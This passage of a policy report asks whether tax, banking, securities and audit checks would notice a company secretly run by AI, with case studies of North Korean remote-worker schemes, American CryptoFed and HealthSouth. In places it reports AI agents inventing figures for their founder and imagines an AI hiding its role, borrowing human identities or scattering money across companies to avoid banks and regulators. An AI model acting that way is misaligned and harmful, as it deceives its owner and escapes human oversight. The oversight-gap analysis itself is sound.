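Computers also compare tax returns with reports from employers, banks and other third parties. The IRS received 4.5 billion of these reports in fiscal year 2025, and closed 987,460 cases in its program for mismatches, about twice the number of audits. For an AI that keeps poor records, this matching is a much more serious obstacle than a low audit rate might suggest. HurumoAI's agents invented about a tenth of what they told their founder, and an AI that invented a tenth of its sales figures could soon receive letters from the IRS. But these letters are about missing amounts, so paying the right amount would usually end the matter.

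An audit can go further, because federal law lets examiners inspect any books, records or other data that may be relevant to the tax, and summon the owner, her employees or her bank to give evidence under oath. Examiners usually begin with a written request for documents, such as bank statements, invoices and payroll records. They may visit the shop, and they often interview the owner about how the business works and who handles the money.

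Suppose the IRS examiner asks the shop owner about 1,000 toilet seat covers. If she says her AI ordered too many, the examiner learns that an AI does the buying. The examiner would then want to know whether the covers were for the business and whether the shop deducted the right amount. A foolish purchase can still be a genuine business expense, so the AI's role might make no difference to the tax.

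The owner may also never meet the examiner, because she can normally send an accountant in her place unless the IRS summons her. The accountant would bring the invoices and might know nothing about the AI. Even if the examiner did learn about the AI, tax confidentiality rules would restrict what the IRS could tell other agencies.

Andon Market's employees may be a better source of evidence than its paperwork. They get their instructions from Luna on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so they know who their manager is. A worker who thinks a business has wrongly treated him as a contractor can file Form SS-8 to ask the IRS to decide. The form has questions about how he gets his assignments and who determines how he does them, and he could name an AI in his answers. Few tax forms could reveal an AI manager so directly, but someone other than the company has to fill this one in, and an online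 business with no staff has no worker to do so.

### Tax rules that do ask who decides

American tax law treats a company as American if it was formed in the United States, wherever its managers are. Some other countries also consider where its decisions are made. The UK taxes any company incorporated there as a resident, and can do the same to a foreign company if its "central management and control" is in the UK. The test comes from a 1906 case in which the House of Lords held that De Beers, a South African mining company, was resident in Britain because its directors actually controlled it from London.

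British courts look beyond a company's papers when deciding where it is resident for tax. In *Unit Construction v Bullock* (1959), the House of Lords held that three African subsidiaries were UK residents because the parent company's directors in London made their decisions, even though the subsidiaries had their own boards. In *Wood v Holden* (2005), the High Court judge distinguished between directors who think about whether to sign and directors who sign "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are". The directors in that case had thought enough for their company to remain resident in the Netherlands. A tribunal in *Laerstate* (2009) added that directors need at least enough information to decide whether to sign.

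That is very nearly the difference between a company supervised by a human and one where the human is in charge only in name. To tell which it is, the tax authority reads emails and minutes, asks what the directors knew, and compares the dates of decisions with the dates of signatures. It would probably find a director in Guernsey who approved an AI's orders within seconds of receiving them. It might then have trouble saying where the company was resident, because the courts have always looked for other people who were really in control. The server's location seems a poor test, since the owner could move the software to another country in an afternoon. A court might well choose the place where somebody could change or overrule the AI. No known reported decision has settled this.

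Tax treaties use a similar idea when two countries claim a company as a resident. The OECD's model treaty used to assign the company to its "place of effective management", where people in substance made its key commercial decisions. Since 2017, the model has left the two tax authorities to agree on where the company is resident, with effective management as one factor among several. Many older treaties keep the original test.

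The OECD's transfer pricing guidelines go into the most detail about decision-making. They govern the prices that companies in the same group charge each other, which affect how much profit each country can tax. Suppose a retail group's Irish subsidiary takes the risk that candles won't sell, and earns a high profit in return. The guidelines allow this only if the subsidiary controls the risk. Its own people must be able to decide whether to take the risk and how to respond to it, and must actually make those decisions. They need relevant experience and information. Signing papers or holding meetings to approve a decision made elsewhere is not enough.

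The subsidiary would probably fail this test if its only employee signed whatever the group's AI proposed. The tax authority could then assign the profit to another company in the group, perhaps the one whose staff set the AI's goals and limits. That possibility would give the subsidiary a strong reason to keep good records of its human decisions, though the authority would have good reason to doubt those records.

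All these rules apply only to companies with some connection to a second country. The transfer pricing rules also require a group of related companies, and the UK exempts most small businesses from its version. A single corporation that sells candles in San Francisco would never have to answer these questions. A large AI-directed group that moved its profits abroad might have to, because a tax authority could gain millions by proving that nobody in the low-tax country was making the decisions.

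## North Korean remote workers: what bank reports reveal about hidden controllers

The IRS mostly sees a company's totals for the year, but a bank sees each payment on the day it happens. Federal law also makes banks ask who owns and controls a company and report transactions that look suspicious. So a bank is more likely than a registry or tax office to notice that the person named in a company's papers doesn't run it.

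The closest real test of whether existing checks would reveal a business run by AI is probably the case of North Korean programmers who take remote jobs at US companies under American names. Their employers pay for ordinary work, but someone other than the person on the payroll does it.

### How a bank checks a business customer

Suppose the shop owner who signs whatever her AI gives her opens a bank account for an LLC. The bank verifies her identity and the company's papers. A 2016 federal rule on customer due diligence also requires the bank to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it. She could truthfully name herself as both, as she could on the application for a tax number. Banks can generally rely on such answers unless they have reason to doubt them.

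Bayern's memberless LLC would have trouble naming the second individual, unless its founder opened the account before she withdrew.

These bank records matter more now that FinCEN has exempted US companies from its ownership register. The Treasury Department's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that investigators can get ownership information from these records through the courts, which makes it harder for people to hide behind companies.

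The bank also asks what the business does and how much money it expects to handle, then builds a risk profile from the answers. A shop with sales of $400,000 a year might expect to take about $33,000 a month by card and make regular payments for stock, rent and wages.

An invented foreign owner might have a harder time with a bank than with the IRS. In June 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued an advisory on people working in the United States without authorization. It encourages banks to consider, along with other risk factors, whether a customer has used an individual taxpayer number to get an account or credit, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Advisory on Financial Crime Risks Posed by “Non-Work Authorized Populations”* (2026). The IRS issues these numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number. The advisory could lead banks to ask these customers more questions,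 though many of them have done nothing wrong.

### From an alert to a report

Once the account is open, software compares its transactions with the customer's profile and with patterns that suggest crime. It might raise an alert if the shop's receipts suddenly tripled, or if money kept going abroad within hours of arriving. An analyst then reviews the account's history and may ask the customer for an explanation. An AI that paid the usual suppliers the usual amounts would probably never trigger an alert.

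If the analyst remains suspicious, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. Banks must generally report transactions of $5,000 or more that they know, suspect or have reason to suspect involve illegal money or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. The same applies to transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer, if the bank can't find a reasonable explanation.

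This last ground is the most relevant to a company run by AI, because the bank doesn't need to identify a crime first. But if the bank asked about a strange order of candles, the shop owner could truthfully say that an AI does the ordering. That is a reasonable explanation, and the analyst could close the alert.

The bank has 30 days to file a report after it detects the facts behind it, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq. The bank must not tell the customer about the report.

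In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to common questions about SARs. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank need not file just because a transaction is close to $10,000, the amount above which it must report cash. The regulators also confirmed that banks don't have to record why they decided against filing, which Norton Rose Fulbright calls a reversal of longstanding guidance. An analyst who learned that an AI ran the shop, and found nothing else odd, could therefore close the case without leaving a written explanation for later investigators.

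The Treasury wants banks to spend less time on minor matters. When FinCEN (2025) announced these answers, it quoted a Treasury official's promise to "de-prioritize low-value activity" and direct resources to the most significant threats. Money Laundering News (2025) argues that the earlier practice cost banks a great deal and often gave investigators little extra information. That may well be right, but an honest candle shop run by software would also be a very low priority for banks.

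### How investigators use the reports

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) that year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which an online business that handles no cash would never trigger. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million SARs for calendar year 2025, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.2 million. The gap seems too large to come only from the different dates, so the two sources probably count reports differently.

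FinCEN doesn't publish the share of SARs that anyone reads. Officials searched its database more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025, with over 61 million of those searches made through other agencies' own systems. The number of searches doesn't show how many reports were read, because a search can return a report that nobody opens.

According to FinCEN, about 20,000 SARs that year included subjects of investigations in five FBI programs, which cover crimes such as complex fraud and public corruption. That is roughly 0.4 percent of all SARs filed. The true share of useful reports must be higher, since hundreds of other agencies can search the database and a report may help years later.

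The IRS's criminal investigators searched the database of bank reports in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal year 2025, and 88.6 percent of the cases they opened had at least one bank filing about the main subject. But only 11.7 percent of their investigations started from a filing, and about nine in ten of those started from a suspicious activity report (SAR). The data therefore seems to help more often with cases that investigators have already opened for another reason, although Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes their chief, Guy Ficco, as calling it "often the first signal" of a problem.

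Investigators can also ask banks to look for a suspect's accounts. They made 1,065 such requests through FinCEN in fiscal year 2025, concerning 6,883 people and entities, and received more than 64,000 positive responses. This is a powerful way to trace an AI that has spread its money over many companies. But investigators need credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering before they can make a request, and an AI running a company is not evidence of either.

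### The North Korean schemes

The United States has largely cut North Korea off from the US financial system, so North Korea earns foreign currency by having programmers work abroad or from home. According to the Treasury Department, together they earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by hiding their nationality. The US government says some have each earned as much as $300,000 a year.

In March 2020 someone contacted Christina Chapman, an American, on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of their company. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman* (2024), describes how she kept employers' laptops in her home so that overseas workers could use them remotely and appear to be in the United States. She also received the workers' pay cheques, forged signatures on them, deposited them at her own bank and sent the money on.

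The scheme put some false information into official records. Employers reported the workers' wages to the IRS and the Social Security Administration under the names of real Americans, which created false tax liabilities for more than 35 people. More than 100 times, the scheme also got false identity details into the government system that checks whether people may work in the United States. That system compares an applicant's details with government records, but it couldn't compare the photograph on a driving licence with the state's copy.

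A case in New Jersey is even closer to an AI-directed company, because it involved shell companies with no employees or operations. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) reports that Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang set up the companies, including Hopana Tech LLC and Independent Lab LLC, to make overseas workers look like staff of real American businesses. The companies' accounts took in millions of dollars from US firms, and much of that money then went overseas.

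| Case | When it ran | Money it made | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | October 2020 to October 2023 | More than $17 million | More than 90 computers at her home |
| The Wangs | About 2021 to October 2024 | More than $5 million | More than 70 laptops and remote access devices, in searches at eight locations |
| Prince and Ashtor | April 2018 to August 2024 | About $866,000 | Evidence of a "laptop farm" at Ashtor's home |

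The details of the third case come from an indictment that The Record summarises. A shorter scheme in Nashville ran for about 13 months, according to Fortune (2026).

The payments probably looked fairly ordinary to the companies making them. Chapman's scheme made a little over $17 million from more than 300 companies, or about $57,000 per company. The Wangs' scheme made about $50,000 per company from around 100 companies. The quality of the work didn't necessarily expose the workers either. The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025) quotes an assessment that they passed technical interviews and did work that satisfied their employers.

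### What exposed the schemes

Hundreds of private companies hired the workers. People connected with Chapman's scheme also tried three times to get jobs at two US government agencies, but the agencies' extra checks caught them each time.

The known evidence against the organizers came largely from searches of their homes. CNN (2024) reports that business records connected three of the jobs to computers the FBI found at Chapman's home. It also reports that Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian accused of running other laptop farms, had shipped her a laptop, which linked the two suspects. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states in which officials seized about 200 computers and 29 financial accounts.

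It is unclear how much the banks contributed. Chapman was depositing cheques made out to other people and sending money abroad, which a bank could well have noticed. But the law forbids banks and officials from revealing that a suspicious activity report exists, except in limited circumstances. Prosecutors therefore wouldn't normally mention one in an indictment, even if Chapman's bank had filed it in the first month.

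Her scheme lasted three years, whether or not the bank reported it. If the bank missed it, monitoring failed to detect a fairly conspicuous fraud. If the bank reported it early, the report didn't lead anyone to stop the scheme quickly, though investigators sometimes let a crime continue while they gather evidence. These are only the schemes that the authorities caught, and others may have lasted longer.

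By the time officials seized 29 accounts in the New Jersey case, the accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars. An AI saving for its own goal might also spend its money before anyone freezes it.

The banks' identity checks seem to have made the schemes harder to run. The Treasury Department found that North Korean workers in Russia had tried to open accounts at US and other Western institutions with fraudulent American documents, so that clients could pay them by direct deposit. Sherwood News describes getting paid and sending the money home as the main difficulty for these schemes, because they depend on outside helpers to do it. These helpers are people with physical addresses, so the FBI can arrest them.

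Such help can be cheap, however. The Record reports that three Americans lent their identities to workers who earned $1.28 million in salaries under their names. One of the Americans, an active-duty soldier, received $51,397, and the other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500. Together they received about 5 percent of the salaries. An AI with no willing owner might find people to lend their identities on similar terms.

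### How an AI-directed company would differ

The North Korean cases show that someone can do ordinary paid work for years without being identified. An AI-directed company that obeyed the law would be harder for a bank to detect than these schemes, because each scheme broke several laws and left evidence that such a company wouldn't.

| What someone might notice | North Korean schemes | AI-directed shop with a willing owner | AI with no willing owner |
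|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the account | A helper's, or a stolen one | The owner's own | A hired, stolen or invented one |
| Where the money goes | Mostly abroad | Stock, rent, wages and the owner | Possibly nowhere, if the AI is saving it |
| Who might complain | Deceived employers and people with stolen identities | Perhaps a customer or worker | Anyone whose identity the AI stole |
| Crime to report | Sanctions violations, fraud and often identity theft | None from the AI's role alone | Probably fraud in opening the account |

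ProSight, a financial industry association, lists frequent transfers through payment platforms, especially to bank accounts in China, as a warning sign of North Korean remote workers. An AI has no family or government to send money to, so it could leave its profits in the company's account and spend them on computing from an American supplier, which would look like a normal business expense.

There would also be no stack of laptops in someone's home, because the AI wouldn't need to pretend to be in the United States if the shop, its owner and its bank account really were there.

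The comparison is closer for an AI that does freelance work under a human's name. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning by several governments, lists signs that online job platforms should look for. They include different names on a worker's profile and payment account, unusually long sessions, and unnaturally high working hours. An AI agent could easily produce the last two. A platform that investigated might well find the AI, but it could also find several people sharing an account. A check for long sessions could also miss agents like Tally, which mostly work in short ones.

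### What a bank could do if it noticed

The best argument that banks could expose a business run by AI is that they can question a customer without proof of a crime, and can usually close the account if they don't like the answers. A registry records whatever name it receives, but a bank may notice that somebody has approved every payment within seconds, day and night, and call the customer to check for fraud.

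An AI with no human collaborator could have serious trouble with that call. It would need a convincing voice and perhaps a face, and the bank might ask the customer to come to a branch. In November 2024 FinCEN issued an alert about schemes that use deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) against financial institutions, so banks already have some reason to doubt a video call. The AI could hire a person to go to the branch, but that person could later tell an investigator who hired him, or at least that he never met whoever did.

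The shop owner could tell the bank that her AI pays the bills. That would give the bank direct evidence of an AI's role, which Ohio and the IRS wouldn't get from her filings. The bank still wouldn't know whether she reads the bills before the AI pays them. If the bank objected to software using her login and closed the account, she could move to a service such as Meow, which allows AI agents.

The bank would also have limited reason to tell anyone else. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information with one another under a federal program, and firms mentioned this sharing in over 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025. But the program is for identifying money laundering and terrorist activity. If an AI lawfully ran 20 small companies, each with an account at a different bank, each bank might learn that its own customer used AI without learning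 about the other 19 companies.

Banks have a strong incentive to focus on detecting crime. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, including on TD Bank for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. A bank that overlooks a lawful AI-run shop faces no comparable penalty, because AI management is not a crime.

Official guidance has so far mostly treated AI as a tool that people use to deceive banks and employers. The joint warning on North Korean workers describes AI as a way for them to hide their identities. FinCEN lists a dozen advisories, alerts and other publications from fiscal year 2025, including the one on deepfakes, but none is about customers who let an AI agent operate their accounts. Meow's spending limits for agents are a private firm's own rules.

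The government could ask banks to look more closely at customers run by AI. In June 2026, within weeks of an executive order and without a new law, it issued an advisory on unauthorized work that gives banks 18 warning signs. The Treasury Department (2026) also asks banks to put a particular code in any related suspicious activity report, which makes the reports easy to find. American Banker's *Regulators issue guidance on detecting illicit payrolls* notes that the advisory says it creates no new obligations. A similar list for companies run by AI might include a customer who can't explain her company's purchases.

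But the June advisory asks banks to look for unlawful employment and the fraud that often goes with it. Orrick (2026) reports that financial institutions identified more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to payroll tax fraud in 2025. A list of signs of AI management would mostly lead banks to lawful businesses, unless Congress first required those businesses to disclose the AI or keep a human in charge.

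## American CryptoFed: securities registration and the size limits that exempt most firms

A company that wants to sell shares or similar investments to the American public has to publish a registration statement. The statement includes the information about managers that a bank would collect and keep private, along with the managers' careers and pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, can review the statement and stop the sale if something is missing.

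American CryptoFed DAO LLC filed such a statement in 2021 while claiming to have no management. This is probably the closest a business has come to telling the SEC that no human was in charge, though no AI ran the company and it had not yet begun operating.

### What the company filed

American CryptoFed was formed in Wyoming on 1 July 2021, the day the state's DAO law took effect. It planned a currency without inflation, with two tokens, Ducat for payments and Locke for voting on the system's rules. In September it filed Form S-1 and Form 10 on consecutive days. Form S-1 registers a sale of securities to the public. *SEC Seeks to Halt 1934 Act Registration of Tokens* (2021) explains that Form 10 registers a class of securities and takes effect automatically after 60 days.

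American CryptoFed wrote in its S-1, which it later attached to its answer to the SEC's allegations (American CryptoFed DAO, 2022), that it had no executive branch or board of directors. It was also unusually frank that its human chief executive was nominal. Marian Orr, the former mayor of Cheyenne, held a "symbolic position" so that regulators would have someone to contact, it said, and it expected to do without a chief executive within three years. MShift, the LLC's only member, paid Orr's $150,000 salary, and the company had promised her 2 billion Locke tokens.

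The company also said little about its accounts. It planned to give tokens away and to pay contributors in tokens, so it claimed that it would never have revenue or costs and needed no accounting or audit. No outside lawyer or accountant had worked on the S-1.

### What the SEC objected to

The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Proposed Findings and Brief in Support* (2023) says that SEC staff phoned the company on 4 October 2021 and explained that even a company with no assets needs audited accounts showing that it has none. The company replied that the staff were asking for information that didn't exist. In November the SEC halted the Form 10, which its enforcement staff called materially deficient and misleading, according to the SEC's *Registration of Two Digital Tokens Halted* (2021). A year later the SEC opened a second case, over the S-1.

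Carol Fox Foelak, an administrative law judge at the SEC, heard five days of evidence and ruled against the company in May 2023. The SEC's *Initial Decision* (2023) relies mainly on the absence of audited accounts and of a lawyer's opinion that the securities were legal. The S-1 also omitted required details of ownership, executive pay and important contracts. Foelak found no proof for a further charge that the company had misled investors by registering the tokens as securities while denying that they were.

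American CryptoFed's filing mostly lacked information that any issuer must give. Nothing in the decision forbids management by algorithm, and the company could have met both of Foelak's main objections by hiring an accountant and a lawyer.

American CryptoFed thought it was impossible to produce audited accounts. Xiaomeng Zhou, one of its organizers, told Cowboy State Daily (*SEC Commission Suspends Registration of Wyoming's First Legally Registered DAO*, 2023) that an accounting firm would have nothing to audit until the tokens traded, and called this a "Catch-22 situation". He had some grounds for complaint, because the one audit firm the company approached had turned it down. But SEC staff testified that new companies with no assets or revenue do submit audited accounts. They also thought American CryptoFed probably had assets and debts, such as a licence to use MShift's intellectual property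 and a $25,000 bill for membership of a mayors' business council.

American CryptoFed explained the missing ownership and pay details partly by arguing that a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) has no directors or managers. The enforcement staff argued that calling the company a DAO was itself misleading, because Zhou, its chief operating officer, and Scott Moeller, its president, exercised discretion over its operations. Foelak didn't rule on that argument.

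Much of the evidence about who understood the business came from questioning these two men. Moeller told his questioners to "talk to Zhou" more than sixty times, and Foelak found that he had no independent understanding of many questions about the company. Such a hearing could well expose a president who signs whatever an AI gives her. But the SEC held this hearing because the company had filed an incomplete form and refused to fix it. An AI-directed company that filed complete forms might never have to answer such questions.

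### How the case ended

Foelak's decision never became final. The SEC agreed to review it, then extended its own deadline six times, according to the docket for *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-21243*. On 2 February 2026 the commissioners accepted the withdrawal of both forms and dismissed both cases. They cited changes in crypto policy since 2021 and took no view on the merits (*Order Dismissing Proceedings*, 2026), so the case left no final ruling on what a company without managers must disclose.

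A month later a Wyoming court barred American CryptoFed from issuing Locke tokens unless it first registered them under state securities law, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Applauds Wyoming District Court's Decision Granting Summary Judgment* (2026). Wyoming had let the company call itself a DAO, but the company still had to follow the rules on selling investments.

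The company has also tried again to register with the SEC. A brief report by the Japanese crypto exchange bitbank, *CryptoFed、LockeトークンのSEC登録に前進*, said that a new Form 10 could take effect on 17 August 2026 if the SEC didn't object. It is unclear whether the form took effect.

The rules for tokens may soon change. According to the dismissal order, SEC staff were considering exemptions and safe harbors for crypto assets, and the comment file for the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* lists meetings as recent as November 2026. If new exemptions let token issuers avoid full registration, a company like American CryptoFed might have to disclose less about who runs it.

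### What registration asks about people

An S-1 must name the company's directors and executive officers and give their ages, their work over the past five years and certain legal problems from the past ten years, such as criminal convictions. It must also disclose the pay of the top executives, the holdings of anyone with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, and large deals between the company and its insiders.

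The SEC's definition of an executive officer includes any person who makes policy for the company, whatever their title. A company therefore can't leave out the human who runs it by giving someone else the title of president. But an AI is not a person, so the definition doesn't cover an AI that runs a company.

The principal executive, financial and accounting officers and a majority of the board, or of the people who perform its functions, must sign the S-1. One person can hold several of these posts. Investors can sue the signers and every director if the S-1 contains a material falsehood.

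A company with no human in charge couldn't complete this form honestly, because it would have nobody to describe and nobody to sign. It would have to leave the items blank, as American CryptoFed partly did, or appoint people for the purpose.

If the shop owner who signs whatever her AI gives her incorporated the shop and offered shares to the public, she would find most of the registration easy. She could accurately give her own age, career, pay and holdings. Describing the business and its risks would be harder, because SEC rules require a company to add any material information needed to keep its other statements from being misleading, and investors would surely want to know that an AI chose all the products and prices. Registration is therefore probably the first ordinary US filing that would require a willing owner to disclose the AI's role.

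She could still write that AI "supports" her decisions, which would sound normal and give an SEC reviewer little reason to doubt her. The investment bank selling the shares would be harder to satisfy, because investors can sue it too. Its lawyers would interview her before the sale and might notice that she couldn't explain her own purchases.

### Which companies have to register

A company comes under these rules mainly by selling securities to the public, listing them on a stock exchange, or meeting the size thresholds in section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 12(g) covers a company with more than $10 million in total assets and a class of shares or other equity securities with at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are mostly institutions and people above certain levels of income or wealth. Congress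 set the asset and holder thresholds in 2012.

Revenue and profit do not count towards the section 12(g) test. Cargill, an agricultural company, has revenue well above $100 billion a year but no publicly traded shares. Roughly 4,000 US companies are listed on an exchange. By the suing states' figures, FinCEN's ownership register once covered about 8,000 companies for every listed one.

One of Bayern's arrangements, an LLC with 1,000 paid members, would have too many investors to stay exempt from registration once its assets passed $10 million, if most of the members weren't accredited and their interests counted as equity securities. It would then have to publish details of its management. In another of his arrangements, two LLCs own each other. Each would have only one holder, so they could grow to any size without reaching the limit on holders.

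American CryptoFed DAO filed its first Form 10 in advance because it expected to give Locke tokens to more than 500 people soon after it started. At the time of filing, fewer than 15 people had received or been promised tokens. If it had stayed that small and sold nothing to the public, it probably wouldn't have had to explain its management to the SEC.

### Private sales and Form D

Under Rule 506(b), the most common exemption from registration, a company can sell any amount of securities to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 others, as long as it doesn't advertise. A related rule allows advertising if every buyer is accredited and the company takes reasonable steps to check this.

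A company that uses either rule must file a short public notice, Form D, within 15 days of its first sale. The notice names the executive officers, directors and promoters, and gives the amount raised and the number of investors. It doesn't include accounts, the officers' careers or a description of how the company makes decisions. The company can also decline to state its revenue range.

On Form D, the shop owner would list herself as executive officer and director. A company can also sell securities to a few well-informed investors under a statutory exemption, without filing the form.

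Smaller public sales have their own rules. A company can raise up to $5 million a year through an online crowdfunding platform, or up to $75 million under Regulation A. Both require disclosures about directors and officers, and the larger Regulation A offerings require audited accounts.

Private investors may learn more than the SEC does. Someone putting $2 million into a candle company would normally want to meet the person running it. Securities fraud laws also apply to private sales, so the owner would take a serious risk if she falsely told investors that she made the decisions. But an AI that funds the company's growth from profits doesn't need outside investors.

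### When a private company needs an audit

No general US law requires private companies to have their accounts audited, though some regulated businesses, such as securities brokers, must. An employer with a large retirement plan usually has to pay for an audit of the plan, but that audit doesn't cover the company's own accounts.

The UK starts from the opposite position. Companies must have an audit unless they qualify for an exemption, and most use the one for small companies. The government raised its limits for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2025. A company is now small if it meets at least two of three conditions:

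- Turnover of no more than £15 million, up from £10.2 million.
- Total assets of no more than £7.5 million, up from £5.1 million.
- No more than 50 employees on average, as before.

An AI-directed company would often meet the third condition easily, so it would need only one of the other two. An online shop with ten employees could have sales of £100 million and avoid an audit if it kept its assets below £7.5 million.

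This makes the British rule more useful against an AI that saves its profits than against one that pays them to an owner. Suppose a company with ten employees and £30 million in turnover starts with £3 million in assets and adds £2 million a year. Its assets would be £9 million at the end of its third year and £11 million at the end of its fourth. A company stops counting as small only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row, so this one would need an audit for its fourth year.

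Splitting the business among subsidiaries wouldn't keep it under the size limits, because the limits then apply to the whole group. One person who owned several companies directly might avoid this, since the group rules apply only when the parent is a company or similar business, not an individual. Banks, insurers and public companies can't use the small-company exemption. Shareholders with 10 percent of the shares can demand an audit.

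### A company with $40 million in revenue

Suppose the shop owner's business moves online and grows to $40 million in annual revenue. It has 12 employees, $15 million in assets and no outside investors. She is still its only shareholder and signs its documents, but the AI makes the decisions.

| Rule | What would trigger it | Her company |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of a public offering | Selling securities to the public without an exemption | No, she sells none |
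| Registration for a stock exchange | Listing securities | No |
| Section 12(g) | More than $10 million in assets, and 2,000 holders or 500 who aren't accredited | No, it has the assets but only one holder |
| Form D | Selling securities under Rule 506 and similar exemptions | No |
| General audit duty for US private companies | None exists | No |
| UK audit, if this were a British company | Exceeding two of the three small-company limits for two years in a row | Yes, in the second such year |

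At an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, the company has turnover of £30 million and assets of £11 million, so a British version would need an audit. The owner could avoid the audit by paying herself enough to bring the assets below about $10 million.

The American company could continue like this indefinitely. If it kept $3 million a year after tax, it would have $45 million in assets after ten years and still only one shareholder. It would report much larger sums on its tax returns than the original shop did, and more money would pass through its bank, but its growth alone wouldn't require the owner to publish anything about her role. She would take on the duties of a listed company, such as signed statements about its accounts and controls, only if she chose to bring in public investors.

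### Lenders, insurers and large customers

Private firms can demand more than the law does. A bank asked to lend this company $5 million would probably want several years of accounts, perhaps audited, and a meeting with the owner. It might make her guarantee the loan personally, and the loan agreement might require her to report any change in management. A bad manager could lose the bank's money, so the bank has a better reason than a tax office to ask about the AI.

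Insurers also ask how a business works before they cover it, and a false answer can give them grounds to refuse a claim. Some have begun to exclude losses caused by generative AI, which gives them a reason to ask directly whether a business uses it. A department store buying $5 million of candles a year might want to see accounts, insurance certificates and safety tests, though it would usually care more about whether the candles arrive than about who makes the supplier's product decisions.

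Licensing bodies sometimes come closest to checking whether a person runs the business. California won't license a building contractor without a qualifying individual who is responsible for directly supervising and controlling the construction work. That person can't just lend a name, and the state can discipline people who rent out their licences. An AI-directed building firm would break the rule if its qualifying individual only signed papers, but most online shops need no comparable licence.

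A business can also avoid many of these checks. The shop owner could skip the loan and sell to thousands of small customers instead of one department store.

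## HealthSouth: officer certification and audit under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

If the owner of the $40 million candle company sold shares to the public, she would have to certify every quarter, in addition to signing a tax return, that the company's accounts were accurate and that she had evaluated the procedures behind them. An outside auditor would check the accounts each year. Once the company was large enough, the auditor would also test those procedures and question the people who carried them out.

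Most of these duties come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Prosecutors first used it against a chief executive in 2003, when they charged Richard Scrushy, the founder of the Alabama hospital chain HealthSouth. He argued that his subordinates had committed the fraud without his knowledge. A human who is only nominally in charge of an AI-directed company could make a similar argument about the AI, and it might well be true.

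### What officers and auditors must do

Section 302 of the act requires officers to certify the annual and quarterly reports that public companies file with the SEC. In the official text on GovInfo, this applies to a company's principal executive and financial officers "or persons performing similar functions", so a company can't avoid certification by leaving those posts empty. One person may sign in both roles. According to Counsel Stack's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact.

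The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, the rule that carries out section 302, also requires the officers to certify that they are responsible for establishing and maintaining the company's controls. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* explains that they must also certify that they have told the auditor, and the directors who oversee the audit, about significant weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by an employee with a significant role in them. An AI isn't an employee, so if a bookkeeping AI invented sales, the owner might not have to report that as employee fraud, but she would almost certainly have to report that the controls had failed to stop it.

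Under Section 906, officers must sign a second certification stating that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. Signing it while knowing that the report does not meet these standards is a crime. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* gives the maximum penalties as 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer acted wilfully.

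Section 404 concerns internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to make a company's accounts reliable, such as checking that goods have arrived before paying the supplier. Managers must assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. At larger companies, the auditor must also examine the managers' assessment and report on it.

### Scrushy's trial

HealthSouth overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. The SEC's complaint alleged that the company reported false figures from 1996 to 2002, according to JURIST's *SEC settles Scrushy accounting fraud case for $81M* (2007). By the end of that period, HealthSouth claimed more than $1.5 billion in accumulated earnings, although it had lost money over its history.

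American Medical News (2005) reported that at least 15 people pleaded guilty, including all five of the company's chief financial officers. All five testified against Scrushy, according to CNN/Money (2005), and prosecutors played secret recordings of his conversations. The defence replied that his subordinates had planned the fraud to raise the share price, then blamed him to save themselves. Scrushy did not testify, according to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005). The jury acquitted him of all 36 charges in June 2005, on the 21st day of deliberations.

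Only one of those charges came under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The magazine CFO describes it as knowingly filing a false report, and legal analysts told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that it was not central to the case. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about the certification rule. It also does not establish that Scrushy was ignorant of the fraud, because jurors had to acquit him if they had a reasonable doubt. He settled the SEC's civil claims for $81 million in 2007, and two years later a court found him liable for $2.88 billion in a civil case, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009). In civil cases, claimants usually only have to show that their account is more likely than not to be true.

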